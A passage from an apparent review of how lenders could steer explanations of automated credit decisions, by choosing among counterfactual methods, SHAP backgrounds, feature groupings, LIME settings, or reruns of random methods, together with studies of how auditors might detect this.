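Brughmans and colleagues ran the largest test of how much choice a provider gets by switching algorithms. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 public tabular datasets and explained 200 cases per model with 12 methods, for a total of 192,000 explanations. Ten methods produce counterfactuals. The other two are SHAP and Anchors, which returns an if-then rule such as "income below $5,000 a month and age over 35 means refusal". They counted a feature as present in a counterfactual if its value changed, in an Anchors explanation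 if it appeared in the rule, and in a SHAP explanation if it was among the top seven.

They then computed two numbers for each case. Relative feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one method leaves out, and that a provider could therefore avoid mentioning. Relative feature span is the share that at least one method includes, and that a provider could therefore blame.

Their example is a woman of 26 from a US census dataset with 14 features. She is widowed, her race is recorded as Native American or Alaskan, and the model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. The ten counterfactual methods answered as follows:

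| Method | Features changed | Race changed | Sex changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR | found no counterfactual | | |
| CFproto | 10 | no | yes |
| WIT | 7 | yes | no |
| GeCo | 5 | yes | no |
| NICE, two versions (nearest real case; plausibility) | 6 | yes | no |
| SEDC | 6 | no | yes |
| DiCE | 2 | no | no |
| NICE, two versions (proximity; sparsity) | 1 | no | no |

CFproto and WIT have five changed features in common, so a provider with only these two methods could avoid any one of the other nine by choosing between them (64% exclusion). Together, the two methods change 12 of the 14 features (86% span). With all ten methods, a provider could avoid any single feature (100% exclusion) and could find a method that changes any feature except losses on investments (93% span). A provider who wants to avoid both race and sex can use DiCE, or the proximity or sparsity version of NICE.

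These are the averages over all 40 datasets:

| Methods available | Exclusion, random forest | Exclusion, neural network | Span, random forest | Span, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that aim only for small or few changes | 97.0% | 97.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Six that also aim for plausibility | 98.6% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| All ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
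| All ten, plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% | 99.8% | 73.9% | 72.8% |

Exclusion was high nearly everywhere. Span ranged from about 20% on a chess dataset to 100% on several others, and neither the number of features nor the model's accuracy explained the differences well. The type of model made little difference. Brughmans and colleagues conclude that a malicious provider can easily leave out a feature of its choice and can often include one.

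Much of the 99.6% is due to most counterfactuals being short, rather than to disagreement between methods. The sparsity version of NICE changes only about 15% of the features on average, so it leaves out about 85% by itself. Access to nine more methods lowers the chance that a randomly chosen feature is unavoidable from about one in seven to one in 250, which is a real gain for the provider.

The measure also counts features one at a time. Suppose a provider had only WIT and SEDC. WIT leaves out the woman's sex and SEDC leaves out her race, so exclusion counts both features as avoidable, even though neither method leaves out the two together. Both methods also change her marital status and her relationship to the head of the household, which are closely tied to sex. SEDC, for example, suggests that she become a man who has never married and whose relationship is "wife". A bank worried about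 discrimination would want a single letter that mentions none of these features.

A third problem is that Brughmans and colleagues did not check whether the models relied on the features a provider might want to hide. A feature that the model ignores is easy to leave out, and each one raises the average. In the example, two results suggest that race may not have mattered. One version of NICE returns the nearest real person with the other prediction, who was Black, 43 years old and had $8,614 in investment gains. The sparsity version found that the $8,614 alone was enough to change the prediction. The change of race in the first answer was therefore unnecessary, and a provider who sent the second would not be hiding anything the first had revealed.

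This also limits a useful rule from Wachter and colleagues. They say that if the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race, because an unnecessary change would only have added distance. The rule doesn't hold for methods that copy all of a real person's features. Even when the closest counterfactual leaves race unchanged, the decision may have depended on race, as Bob's letter to Alice showed.

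The features that no method can avoid are probably the ones that matter most to the model, and an average over all features hides them. On monk3, a dataset with six features, exclusion for the ten counterfactual methods was 95.6% with the neural network. That is about one unavoidable feature for every four cases, so a provider that wanted to leave out the decisive feature could fail fairly often.

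For the census dataset itself, though, exclusion with all ten methods rounded to 100% for both models, as it did for the German credit data. Whatever feature those models relied on, including sex and race in the census data, at least one method left it out in practically every case. This is better evidence for Brughmans and colleagues' conclusion than the average is. However, some methods sometimes find no counterfactual, as CBR did here, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted those failures. Counting a failure as an explanation with no features would automatically push exclusion to 100%.

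If the model approves at least one woman, her application is a valid counterfactual for Alice that leaves gender unchanged. A search that isn't allowed to change gender can therefore fail only if the search is poor or the model refuses all women. However, avoiding gender may require the applicant to change more. In the five-candidate table, it requires one extra change. If a model accepts only women with enormous salaries, the letter would have to ask for an enormous salary, and Alice might doubt the explanation. Brughmans and colleagues measured whether at least one method omits a feature, but not how much more that method demands of the applicant, so their study doesn't show how often an explanation that omits the feature would also be believable.

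### Good advice or a convenient omission

Bob has a good defence for barring gender from the search, because Alice cannot act on it. Telling her she would have got the loan as a man doesn't help her get one. Mothilal and colleagues built the restriction into DiCE for this reason, giving race as an example of something people can hardly change. The tutorial introduces it as a way to vary only the features "that it makes sense to vary". Researchers who work on counterfactuals call this actionability and treat it as a mark of quality. But a lender with something to hide might well enter the same list of features as a conscientious one.

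The defence is right about advice, but it is weaker when the applicant wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly. Mothilal and colleagues recognise this use too, noting that people who build or audit models can use counterfactuals that change race or gender to expose bias. The defence holds up well if the bank bars gender from the search for Alice's letter but also runs an unrestricted search for whoever checks the model. If it runs only the restricted search, nobody at the bank learns about the gender rule either. The wording of the letter also matters. With gender left out, the letter can honestly say "Here is one way to be approved next time", but not "We refused you because of your income".

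It also matters who lists the features that can change. Laugel and colleagues describe methods that let the user do this, on the reasoning that whether advice is actionable depends on the person who has to act on it. DiCE takes the list from whoever runs the program, which in a bank is not Alice. Some features are also harder to classify than sex or race. Age goes up by itself, and "apply again when you are 31" is usable advice, so a lender that excludes age as not actionable is making a questionable choice, which also keeps age out of its letters.

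Barocas and colleagues think this discretion is the underlying problem. The law requires explanations partly to give applicants some power against the lender. But an explanation has to be short to be useful, so the lender has to decide what to leave out. The requirement therefore gives lenders a new kind of power that few people anticipated, which they use paternalistically at best and in their own interest at worst. Barocas and colleagues compare this with hiring a lawyer, who also makes decisions for a client and gives answers the client may not understand. Few people would see that as a loss of autonomy, but a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a legal duty to act in the client's interest.

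They give an example of self-dealing that doesn't involve sensitive features. A lender decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend, so its counterfactual has to aim at a particular rate, and the lender could choose the one that earns it the most. An applicant who learns that more income would get her a loan might raise her income and accept an expensive loan, without knowing that paying off debt first would have got her a cheaper one.

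Leaving features out can also make the advice unreliable. A counterfactual leads to a different decision only if everything else stays the same, and an applicant who doesn't know that a feature counts won't know to keep it the same. Barocas and colleagues describe someone whose letter advises her to earn more and owe less. The letter doesn't mention that length of employment also counts, so she changes jobs to raise her income and is refused again. Marital status is an obvious feature to keep out of the search, but unlike sex and race, it often changes between applications. If the model favours married applicants and a woman divorces before she reapplies, the bank may refuse her even though she followed all of its advice.

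## Changing the settings of one method

A bank that uses the same method for every refused applicant can still steer the explanations by changing the method's settings, which is the second strategy on Goethals and colleagues' list. For SHAP, the background dataset is probably the setting that matters most to Alice.

### The background dataset sets the question

Write N for the set of all n features and S for a group of them, which game theorists call a coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is

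φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. The second bracket is the change in value when i joins the coalition. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the formula gives the average over orders described earlier.

The formula doesn't define v(S), the value of a coalition. The usual version of SHAP keeps Alice's own values for the features in S, takes the rest from a case z in the background dataset, runs the model on the mixture, and averages over all the background cases:

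v(S) = average over z of f(Alice's values for S, z's values for the rest)

Suppose Bob's bank calculated a simple score by starting with a constant b, adding 0.01 for every €1,000 of income, and subtracting 0.2 if the applicant is a woman. Alice earns €25,000, so her score is b + 0.25 − 0.20 = b + 0.05.

Bob first compares Alice with all applicants, who earn €40,000 on average and half of whom are women. Their average score is b + 0.30, which is the value with both features absent. Filling in only Alice's sex lowers it to b + 0.20, filling in only her income lowers it to b + 0.15, and filling in both lowers it to b + 0.05. Each feature lowers the score by the same amount whether it is filled in first or second, so the SHAP values are −0.10 for sex and −0.15 for income. They add up to −0.25, which is Alice's score minus the average.

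Then Bob compares Alice with women only, who earn €30,000 on average (so the men average €50,000). Replacing her sex with another woman's changes nothing, so sex gets zero.

| Background | Average score | Sex | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | b + 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Women only | b + 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Men only | b + 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| One branch, 80% women | b + 0.18 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.13 |

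In every row the values add up to Alice's score minus the background average, as SHAP requires. Each row explains why she scored lower than a different reference, such as a typical applicant or a typical woman. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far each input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input would have been instead. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* concludes that two backgrounds define two different sets of target values, so neither result is a poor estimate of the other.

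None of the backgrounds in the table is neutral. US guidance on principal reasons allows a lender to compare an applicant with everyone who applied or with those who only just passed. If the model favours men, the second group will have a higher proportion of men, and gender will get a larger share of the explanation. Women-only comparisons also have respectable support. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* suggests comparing a refused loan applicant with a reference case that matches her on everything she cannot change, so that the explanation includes only things she can change. For Alice, that means comparing her with women. This is sound advice if she wants to know what to do next, but it hides the gender rule, just as barring gender from a counterfactual search does. When no single reference case is more compelling than another, the paper proposes averaging over random ones,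 but someone still has to choose the population to draw them from.

A bank that chooses a background carelessly can also make sex more prominent in the explanation. If Bob compares Alice with applicants who have similar incomes, averaging €25,000, and 80% of them are women, income gets zero and sex gets −0.04, so sex is the only reason on the list.

Bordt and colleagues show the effect with an artificial dataset of two groups. They computed SHAP values for one person in the first group, against that group alone and then against everyone. The credit moved almost entirely from one feature to the other.

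*RelShap* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as its distribution matches that of the training data, and that skewed references cause the problems. This is true of two random samples of the same applicants. It doesn't help with Alice's question, because the women-only and branch-only backgrounds are skewed on purpose, each for a plausible reason.

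Even when the background is one artificial applicant with every feature set to zero, the bank can change the explanation by changing how it codes a feature. If it codes men as 0 and women as 1, the artificial applicant is a man and Alice's sex gets −0.2, but if it swaps the codes, her sex gets 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which being male gets either 0 or −10 depending on the coding, and notes that using the feature averages as the background gives the same result under both codings.

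### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The calculation above draws the missing values from the background, ignoring the values Alice keeps. The conditional version instead draws them only from background cases that resemble her on the features she keeps.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two versions on a model whose output equals the first of two features, using data where both features are always equal, half the time 0 and half the time 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The unconditional version gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0. The conditional version gives each 0.25, because knowing either value reveals the other. They conclude that the unconditional version is right, because only it gives 0 to features the model doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee had proposed the conditional version in theory and used the unconditional one as an approximation.

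This matters to a provider because an application form may contain fields that indicate sex, such as a title or a first name. Suppose the model uses only sex, and four other fields match it perfectly. The conditional version splits the credit equally among the five, so sex gets a fifth of what it would otherwise get. With real, imperfect proxies the reduction would be smaller, but it would still favour the provider.

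The conditional version can also give credit to features the model doesn't use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional calculation gave credit to those seven as well. If every one of an applicant's values, such as her exact income, is unique in the data, all her features get equal credit whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal reduces this problem, but someone has to decide how similar they must be.

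Software can make the choice without anyone noticing. Most of the SHAP library uses the unconditional version, but *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the library's program for tree-based models does not if the user supplies no background data.

### A biased background that passes statistical checks

Laberge and colleagues then asked whether a company could skew the background without an auditor noticing. In their scenario, the auditor has the model's scores for the company's whole dataset and sees that one group, say women, scores lower on average than men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features that happen to differ between the groups. To test this, the auditor computes SHAP values for the women against a background of men and averages them, which splits the gap among the features. To protect privacy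 and limit computation, the company hands over only a sample of each group.

The company draws the sample of women honestly. For each man j in its data, it then computes Φⱼ, the average SHAP value of sex when the sampled women are compared with that man alone. The auditor's result for sex will be roughly the average of Φⱼ over whichever men are in the sample, so the company gives each man a weight ωⱼ and chooses the weights that minimise

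β Σ ωⱼΦⱼ + λW

Here β is +1 or −1, the sign of the unmanipulated result, so the first term pushes the value for sex towards zero. W is the Wasserstein distance between the men's scores before and after reweighting, which is the least total movement of scores needed to turn one distribution into the other. The W term keeps the chosen men's scores close to those of men in general, and λ sets its weight.

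The company then lowers λ step by step. At each step it draws 100 trial samples using the new weights and runs the auditor's tests on them. It keeps the weights that hide the most while the tests catch no more than a set share of the samples, 10% in the paper's example.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores in the sample with that of a fresh random sample, and a Wald test checks whether the sample's average score is further from the group's average than would be expected by chance. On honest samples, the tests raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

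Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200, using neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model:

| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive feature | Median cut in its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,150 defendants) | reoffending | race | about 90% |
| Marketing (41,175 bank customers) | taking out a deposit | age | about 90% |
| Adult Income (48,842 people) | income above $50,000 | gender | about 50% |
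| Communities (1,994 US communities) | low violent crime | share of white residents | about 50% |

The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. In one Adult Income example, gender moved from the most negative feature to sixth place. Redrawing random samples for the same computing time and keeping the best one hid less. An older technique that edits the background cases also hid less, and the tests routinely caught it.

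The evidence is strong, but only for a narrow setting. The tests compare only the model's scores, because the auditor in the scenario never sees the applicants' other details for the full dataset. An auditor with those details could also compare the incomes and ages of the sampled men with those of all men, and if the auditor drew the sample, the company couldn't bias it. The paper also studies explanations of a gap between groups, not of a single refusal. The same reweighting would apply to Alice alone, since she is a group of one, but the paper doesn't measure how much it would hide.

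The attack also requires a model in which sex counts more when a woman is compared with some men than with others, as it usually does in large tree-based models and neural networks. It would not work on Alice's simple score, where a woman loses exactly 0.20 whichever men Bob picks for the comparison.

### Regrouping age or race

A provider can also change how the explanation program represents a feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ann, an invented 30-year-old applicant whom a lender refuses. Her age is unusually low among the lender's customers, so SHAP gives it a lot of weight. When the lender groups ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", Ann falls into the typical group and her age seems to matter much less.

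In one reported example using real US census data, sorting age into 12 equal ranges cut its SHAP value for one person from 0.99 to 0.37 without any change to the model. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth.

The largest shift in the paper, 20 places, comes from a different set of experiments in which Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the regrouped data each time, so it reflects changes in both the model and the explanation. A feature can move 20 places even though this dataset has only eight features because they split features such as occupation into one yes-or-no column per category, which makes the ranking much longer.

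Another set of experiments uses regrouping as a deliberate attack. The paper says that in these experiments the model was trained on the original ages and only the explainer's input changed, but its formal description of the attack has the model trained on the regrouped feature. The first account matches the stated aim of hiding a feature without retraining. A search program tried 300 sets of age boundaries and kept those that pushed age furthest down the ranking. On a task that predicts who has public health insurance, merging the race categories into two, one for White and Black people and one for everyone else, brought the importance of race close to zero.

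The attack leaves evidence because SHAP values should add up to the decision the model made, and after the attack they sometimes don't. They did for at least 98% of people after race was regrouped, but for only 88.6% with two age groups on the income task. In that case, the explanation added up to the opposite decision for about one person in nine.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows where the mismatch comes from. If a bank groups ages before passing them to an unchanged model, the SHAP values are exactly those it would get by replacing each age, both the applicant's and those in the background data, with the middle of its group. With three equal age ranges, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29. This would hardly affect Ann, but a 40-year-old would receive an explanation for someone eleven years younger. Grouping therefore changes the case being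 explained as well as the background.

Patel also measured how much ordinary regrouping changes an explanation. He trained a model on the Adult Income data, froze it, and explained its output for 120 people with age in three, five or ten groups. He compared each change with the change from rerunning the same program on the original ages. Across all six set-ups, regrouping changed SHAP's value for age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning did. It changed LIME's value by more than rerunning did in only two of the six.

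However, the rankings barely changed. In every set-up, regrouping didn't change the typical person's three most important features, and only the coarsest grouping usually moved age by a place or more. A letter that lists three reasons would mostly have stayed the same. This doesn't contradict the attack by Hwang and colleagues, because Patel used routine groups and did not search for boundaries that would hide age. Together the two studies suggest that regrouping rarely hides a feature by accident, and that a provider who wants to hide one has to search for boundaries that do so, which leaves some explanations that no longer add up.

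### LIME's kernel width and number of samples

LIME's kernel width σ sets how fast a variant's weight falls with its distance from the real application. A variant at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²).

Suppose David, a 40-year-old applicant, would score 0.5 at age 20, 0.4 at 30, 0.5 at 40, 0.6 at 50 and 0.2 at 60, with everything else the same. LIME uses these five ages as its variants, and ten years counts as a distance of 1.

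| Kernel width | Weight of ages 30 and 50 | Weight of ages 20 and 60 | LIME's coefficient for age, per ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | +0.07 |
| 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.64 | −0.03 |

At a width of 1, LIME's fit mostly reflects the rise between ages 30 and 50, so being older appears to help David. At 3, it also reflects the drop at 60, and being older appears to hurt him. At 1.65, the two effects cancel. At 0.1, the other ages carry so little weight that a small penalty in LIME's regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, determines the result. Bob can therefore choose whether the explanation shows that age helped David, hurt him or had no effect.

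Researchers have found each of these behaviours in LIME itself. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used three widths to explain the same prediction by a model trained on wine data and got drastically different explanations. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies, even when it is large enough to be among the few a user looks at. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that a poor choice of width can set an important feature's coefficient to zero, so the explanation omits that feature.

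These papers treat the problem as an accident, but a provider who wants to hide a feature from the explanation could look for such a width on purpose. This would be harder with gender than with age, because gender usually has only two values in these datasets. There is then no curve for the width to smooth over, and gender's coefficient depends on the width only if the effect of gender varies with other features. The wine example shows that the width matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that a bank could find one that removes gender and leaves a believable list.

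There is no agreed kernel width to hold a provider to. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large width and finds the software's default satisfactory. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider kernel makes explanations more stable but worsens the fit. In a simulation with a known pattern, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller widths recovered the pattern more clearly, and it reports no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width on real data. *BayLIME* (2020) also reports no effective method for finding the best setting, but suggests that a few trials are enough to establish a sensible range. Such a range excludes 0.1, but probably not both 1 and 3.

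When LIME generates too few variants, features the model ignores get nonzero coefficients by chance. Generating more variants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Patel used 5,000 per explanation, and LIME's rankings still changed more between two identical runs than SHAP's did. A provider that uses few variants gets more varied results to pick from.

LIME also has a setting, on by default, that sorts numerical features into four groups before fitting. The coefficient for age is then the effect of belonging to one age group rather than another, whereas without grouping it is a slope. Patel ran LIME both ways, and the typical fit was better with grouping (an R² of 0.62 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect). A provider could therefore defend grouping for its better fit, or defend turning it off because the slope is a more direct answer about age.

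### If an auditor asks for the settings

Settings are a short list of values in a program, so an auditor can demand the list and rerun the explanation. Whether that reveals that the provider shaped the explanation depends on how unusual the values look.

An auditor can spot some of these choices. If the bank's records show that it compares women with women and men with men, the auditor can tell without running anything that sex could never get any credit in the explanations. The base values also reveal this. Under Alice's simple score, they are b + 0.10 for women and b + 0.50 for men. A man with her income would score 0.20 more than she did, yet neither explanation would give sex any credit. Settings that change from one applicant to the next also stand out, such as a kernel width of 1.65 for David when everyone else gets the default. So do age groups with odd boundaries and SHAP values that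 add up to an approval for someone the bank refused.

Other settings look ordinary because a careful analyst might also choose last year's applicants, approved applicants or applicants at this branch as the background. In the example, choosing the branch shrinks the value for sex from −0.10 to −0.04, and the records would show only that the bank compares people with others in their area. The company in the Laberge scenario can even hand over the 200 background cases. The auditor reruns SHAP on them, gets exactly the company's result and finds that the sample passes the tests, so the disclosure makes the explanation look better supported than it is.

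Bordt and colleagues consider an auditor who gets the source code and the training data as well. They accept that this auditor could check that the parameter choices are sensible and rule out outright manipulation. They also accept that some settings may have good defaults, and mention work on choosing LIME's width in a principled way. But they see no clear criteria for picking the reference data in a field like lending, so the auditor would struggle to say which of two ordinary reference datasets is right.

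Even if Bob chose the method and settings that scored best on a standard test of explanation quality, that result can depend on the test's own settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) improved a method's score by as much as 130% by changing only the settings of such tests. On one set of chest X-rays, it could make any of three explanation methods score best. Changing the settings had less effect on other datasets, but could still narrow the gaps between the methods until the test no longer clearly favoured one.

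## Rerunning a random method until the result suits

A bank can use the same method and settings for every customer and still steer an individual explanation. The third strategy that Goethals and colleagues list exploits the random numbers that many explanation programs use. Bob runs the program on Alice's application. If the explanation mentions gender, he discards it and reruns the program until he gets one he likes.

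He then sends that explanation and records its random seed, the number that determines the program's random draws. Anyone who reruns the program with that seed will get the same explanation Alice got, but the record doesn't include the runs he threw away.

### Where the randomness enters

The usual version of LIME draws each feature of a variant separately from a bell curve with the same average and spread as the bank's data (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, 2020). It then keeps only a few features for the explanation, usually with a technique called the lasso. When two features are almost equally useful, a slightly different set of variants can change which one the lasso keeps. Every run uses different variants unless the user sets a seed in advance (*Green LIME*, 2025).

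General-purpose SHAP programs are random in two places. Running the model on every past applicant takes a long time, so users often draw only about 100 background cases at random. The programs also need a value for each coalition of features. They can compute all 1,024 coalitions of ten features, but sixteen features form 65,536, so the programs usually sample them.

DiCE can search by making random changes to an application and keeping those that flip the decision.

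A random background can change a SHAP value, as in Alice's simple score, where a woman loses 0.20. The SHAP value of a woman's sex is −0.20 times the share of men in the background, or −0.10 if the background is all applicants, half of whom are women. If Bob follows the bank's written procedure and draws ten applicants at random, there is a 5.5% chance that at least eight are women, which makes the value −0.04 or closer to zero.

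### How fast repeated tries add up

Suppose each run has the same chance p of giving an explanation that suits Bob. The chance that at least one of k runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per run | Chance after 10 runs | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 2 | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | 7 | 29 |
| 3% | 26% | 23 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 693 | 2,995 |

With ten background cases, Bob needs 13 runs for a better than even chance of getting at least eight women. With 100 background cases, he would need at least 80 women for the same effect, and each run has about a one in 1.8 billion chance of producing that. Rerunning therefore helps Bob only when the unwelcome result already changes easily from run to run.

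The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so each run needs fresh random numbers. It also requires p for one applicant and one unwanted feature. Published studies instead measure how often two runs differ, averaged over many people.

### How much SHAP changes between runs

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* has the most detailed measurements. Its main tests cover four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers), ACS Income (45,960 people in a US census survey) and Diabetes (392 patients). On each, the researchers trained five types of model, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They then explained each test case five times with the model fixed, using a different random background of 100 cases each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per person.

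Their main measure, top-3 Jaccard distance, compares the three features with the largest SHAP values in each of two runs, ignoring whether they count for or against. It is 1 minus the fraction of all listed features that appear on both lists. The distance is 0 if the lists are identical, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ, and 1 if all three differ.

To judge whether a distance is large, the researchers built a randomised baseline. They took one ranking of the features and generated pairs of randomly disturbed copies, with heavily disturbed copies less likely. The average distance between the copies depends on how strong the disturbance is, and they used the lowest average as the threshold, which was 0.298 for German Credit. But any change to the top three gives a distance of at least 0.5, so a pair of runs exceeds the threshold whenever a single feature differs, and the baseline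 adds little to a plain count of changed lists.

These are the results for FT-Transformer with random backgrounds:

| Dataset | People explained | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | People whose leading feature changed within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

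On ACS Income, 24% of pairs had a different top three. An improved sampler called CTE, which picks 100 cases that together resemble the full data, lowered the rate on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0% but didn't help on the two small datasets.

Averaging each person's five runs gave an overall leading feature. That feature came first in about 96 to 97% of individual runs on German Credit and Diabetes, so most of the changes on these small datasets were further down the list. On Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70.2% of runs (80.3% with CTE). On a separate heart-patient dataset with 278 features, the leading feature differed in 34 to 38% of pairs and the top three in 78 to 84%.

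One German Credit applicant shows how far the explanations can move. The model gave this person a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so the decision wasn't close. One run listed the loan amount, existing loans and loan duration as the top three reasons, and another listed savings, checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the results were:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
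|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

A lender could keep any one of these six features out of the top three by choosing among only five runs. This is an extreme case, though. For the typical person in this dataset, the same three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

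The pooled rates are also a poor guide to any one person's p. On German Credit, all the changes of leading feature came from 16 of the 198 applicants, and for those 16 the leading feature differed in more than half of the pairs. It never changed for the other 182, but five runs are too few to show that it is stable, since a feature with a 10% chance of losing first place in each run would keep it through all five 59% of the time.

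The high rate on Give Me Some Credit also may not apply to high-risk borrowers, the people who would get a refusal letter. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that data fell seriously behind on payments, so most of the 9,000 explanations were probably for people a lender would accept. The researchers suggest that when no feature moves the score much, small fluctuations are enough to reorder the list. They don't report the rate for high-risk borrowers separately.

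### Why the usual check misses it

The standard measure of the distance between two SHAP explanations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. By this measure, the share of pairs above the random baseline rounded to zero on all four main datasets. With ten features, the baseline formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, but if two features with values of 0.051 and 0.049 swap places, the distance is 0.003.

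A bank that validates its explanation software this way would find it stable and could report that in good faith. Whether the swap matters depends on what the customer sees. The numbers would show that the two features counted almost equally, but a ranked list or the top few reasons would not.

K-Means, a clustering method, summarises the data as 100 typical cases instead of drawing 100 real ones at random, so the explanations hardly change between runs. But they can differ from the explanations that use all the training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the full-data explanations, compared with 6% for random backgrounds and 16% for CTE. Across the five model types, the K-Means figure ranged from 78 to 90%.

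A bank that adopts K-Means can no longer rerun the method until the result suits it. An auditor can repeat the bank's explanations and get nearly the same result every time, even where the full data would have given other reasons. Stability is therefore no evidence that the listed reasons are the ones most lenders would expect SHAP to give.

### How much LIME and counterfactual programs change

LIME's variation between runs is better known. In *S-LIME* (not the similarly named method by Gaudel et al.), Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 variants of the case and listed five features. Only three features appeared in every run.

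The instability was much worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs for each of two patients, using Jaccard similarity (1 minus the distance above). The average similarity between the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for the other, so two runs typically shared about two or fewer of their top five features.

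How much LIME's explanations vary between runs depends on its settings. Visani and colleagues ran it ten times on one borrower, using a model trained on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. The ten explanations were consistent with well-chosen settings, but all differed with a poor kernel width and regression penalty. A provider could therefore choose settings that make LIME unstable and rerun it until the result suits, although the settings would then be on record.

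Goethals and colleagues cite a benchmark that ran ten counterfactual programs twice on the same cases from 22 datasets, with the same model and settings. Six, including DiCE, always returned the same counterfactual. The least stable program, which estimates the model's slopes from its outputs, returned the same counterfactual in only 18% of tests on numerical data and 30% on mixed numerical and categorical data.

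None of the programs that varied in that benchmark let the user set a random seed. If Bob used one of them, an auditor who got a different counterfactual could not tell whether Bob had run it once or fifty times. The result for DiCE is less reassuring than it looks, because a program with a seed setting repeats its output while the seed stays the same, and Bob can change the seed.

### What limits the strategy

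Computing time is not much of an obstacle. In the SHAP study, one run over all 9,000 people in the Give Me Some Credit test set took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, 23 runs for Alice alone would take about four minutes. The ten LIME runs on the Italian borrower took under 12 seconds on a laptop.

Larger samples limit what rerunning can achieve. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 cases to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%, but required about 16 times as many model evaluations. On Diabetes, the differences almost disappeared when all 313 training cases were used. On German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks with the full training data, at least with the samplers other than K-Means. That dataset has sixteen features, so the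 program was still sampling coalitions.

For LIME, Zhou and colleagues propose a method that chooses how many variants to generate. Each time it adds a feature to the list, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would explain. If not, it calculates how many variants the test needs and starts again. For example, if the lead is one standard error and the test requires 1.64, it needs about 2.7 times as many variants. On the breast cancer case, this made the top four features identical in all 20 runs. The method needs an upper limit on the number of variants, because no number will separate two features with exactly equal influence.

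These remedies cost money that even an honest bank may prefer to save. *BayLIME* notes that running the model takes up most of LIME's time, so the effective way to speed up LIME is to use fewer variants, which makes the explanations less consistent. A small sample is therefore not evidence of bad intent.

Deterministic methods remove this option. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression model. A deterministic version of LIME replaces the random variants with real cases from the training data, but Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly where there are few such cases. Fixing the seed, which seems the easiest remedy, works only if the bank commits to it before seeing any results, so Hinns and colleagues want providers to declare seeds in advance (see the section on detection).

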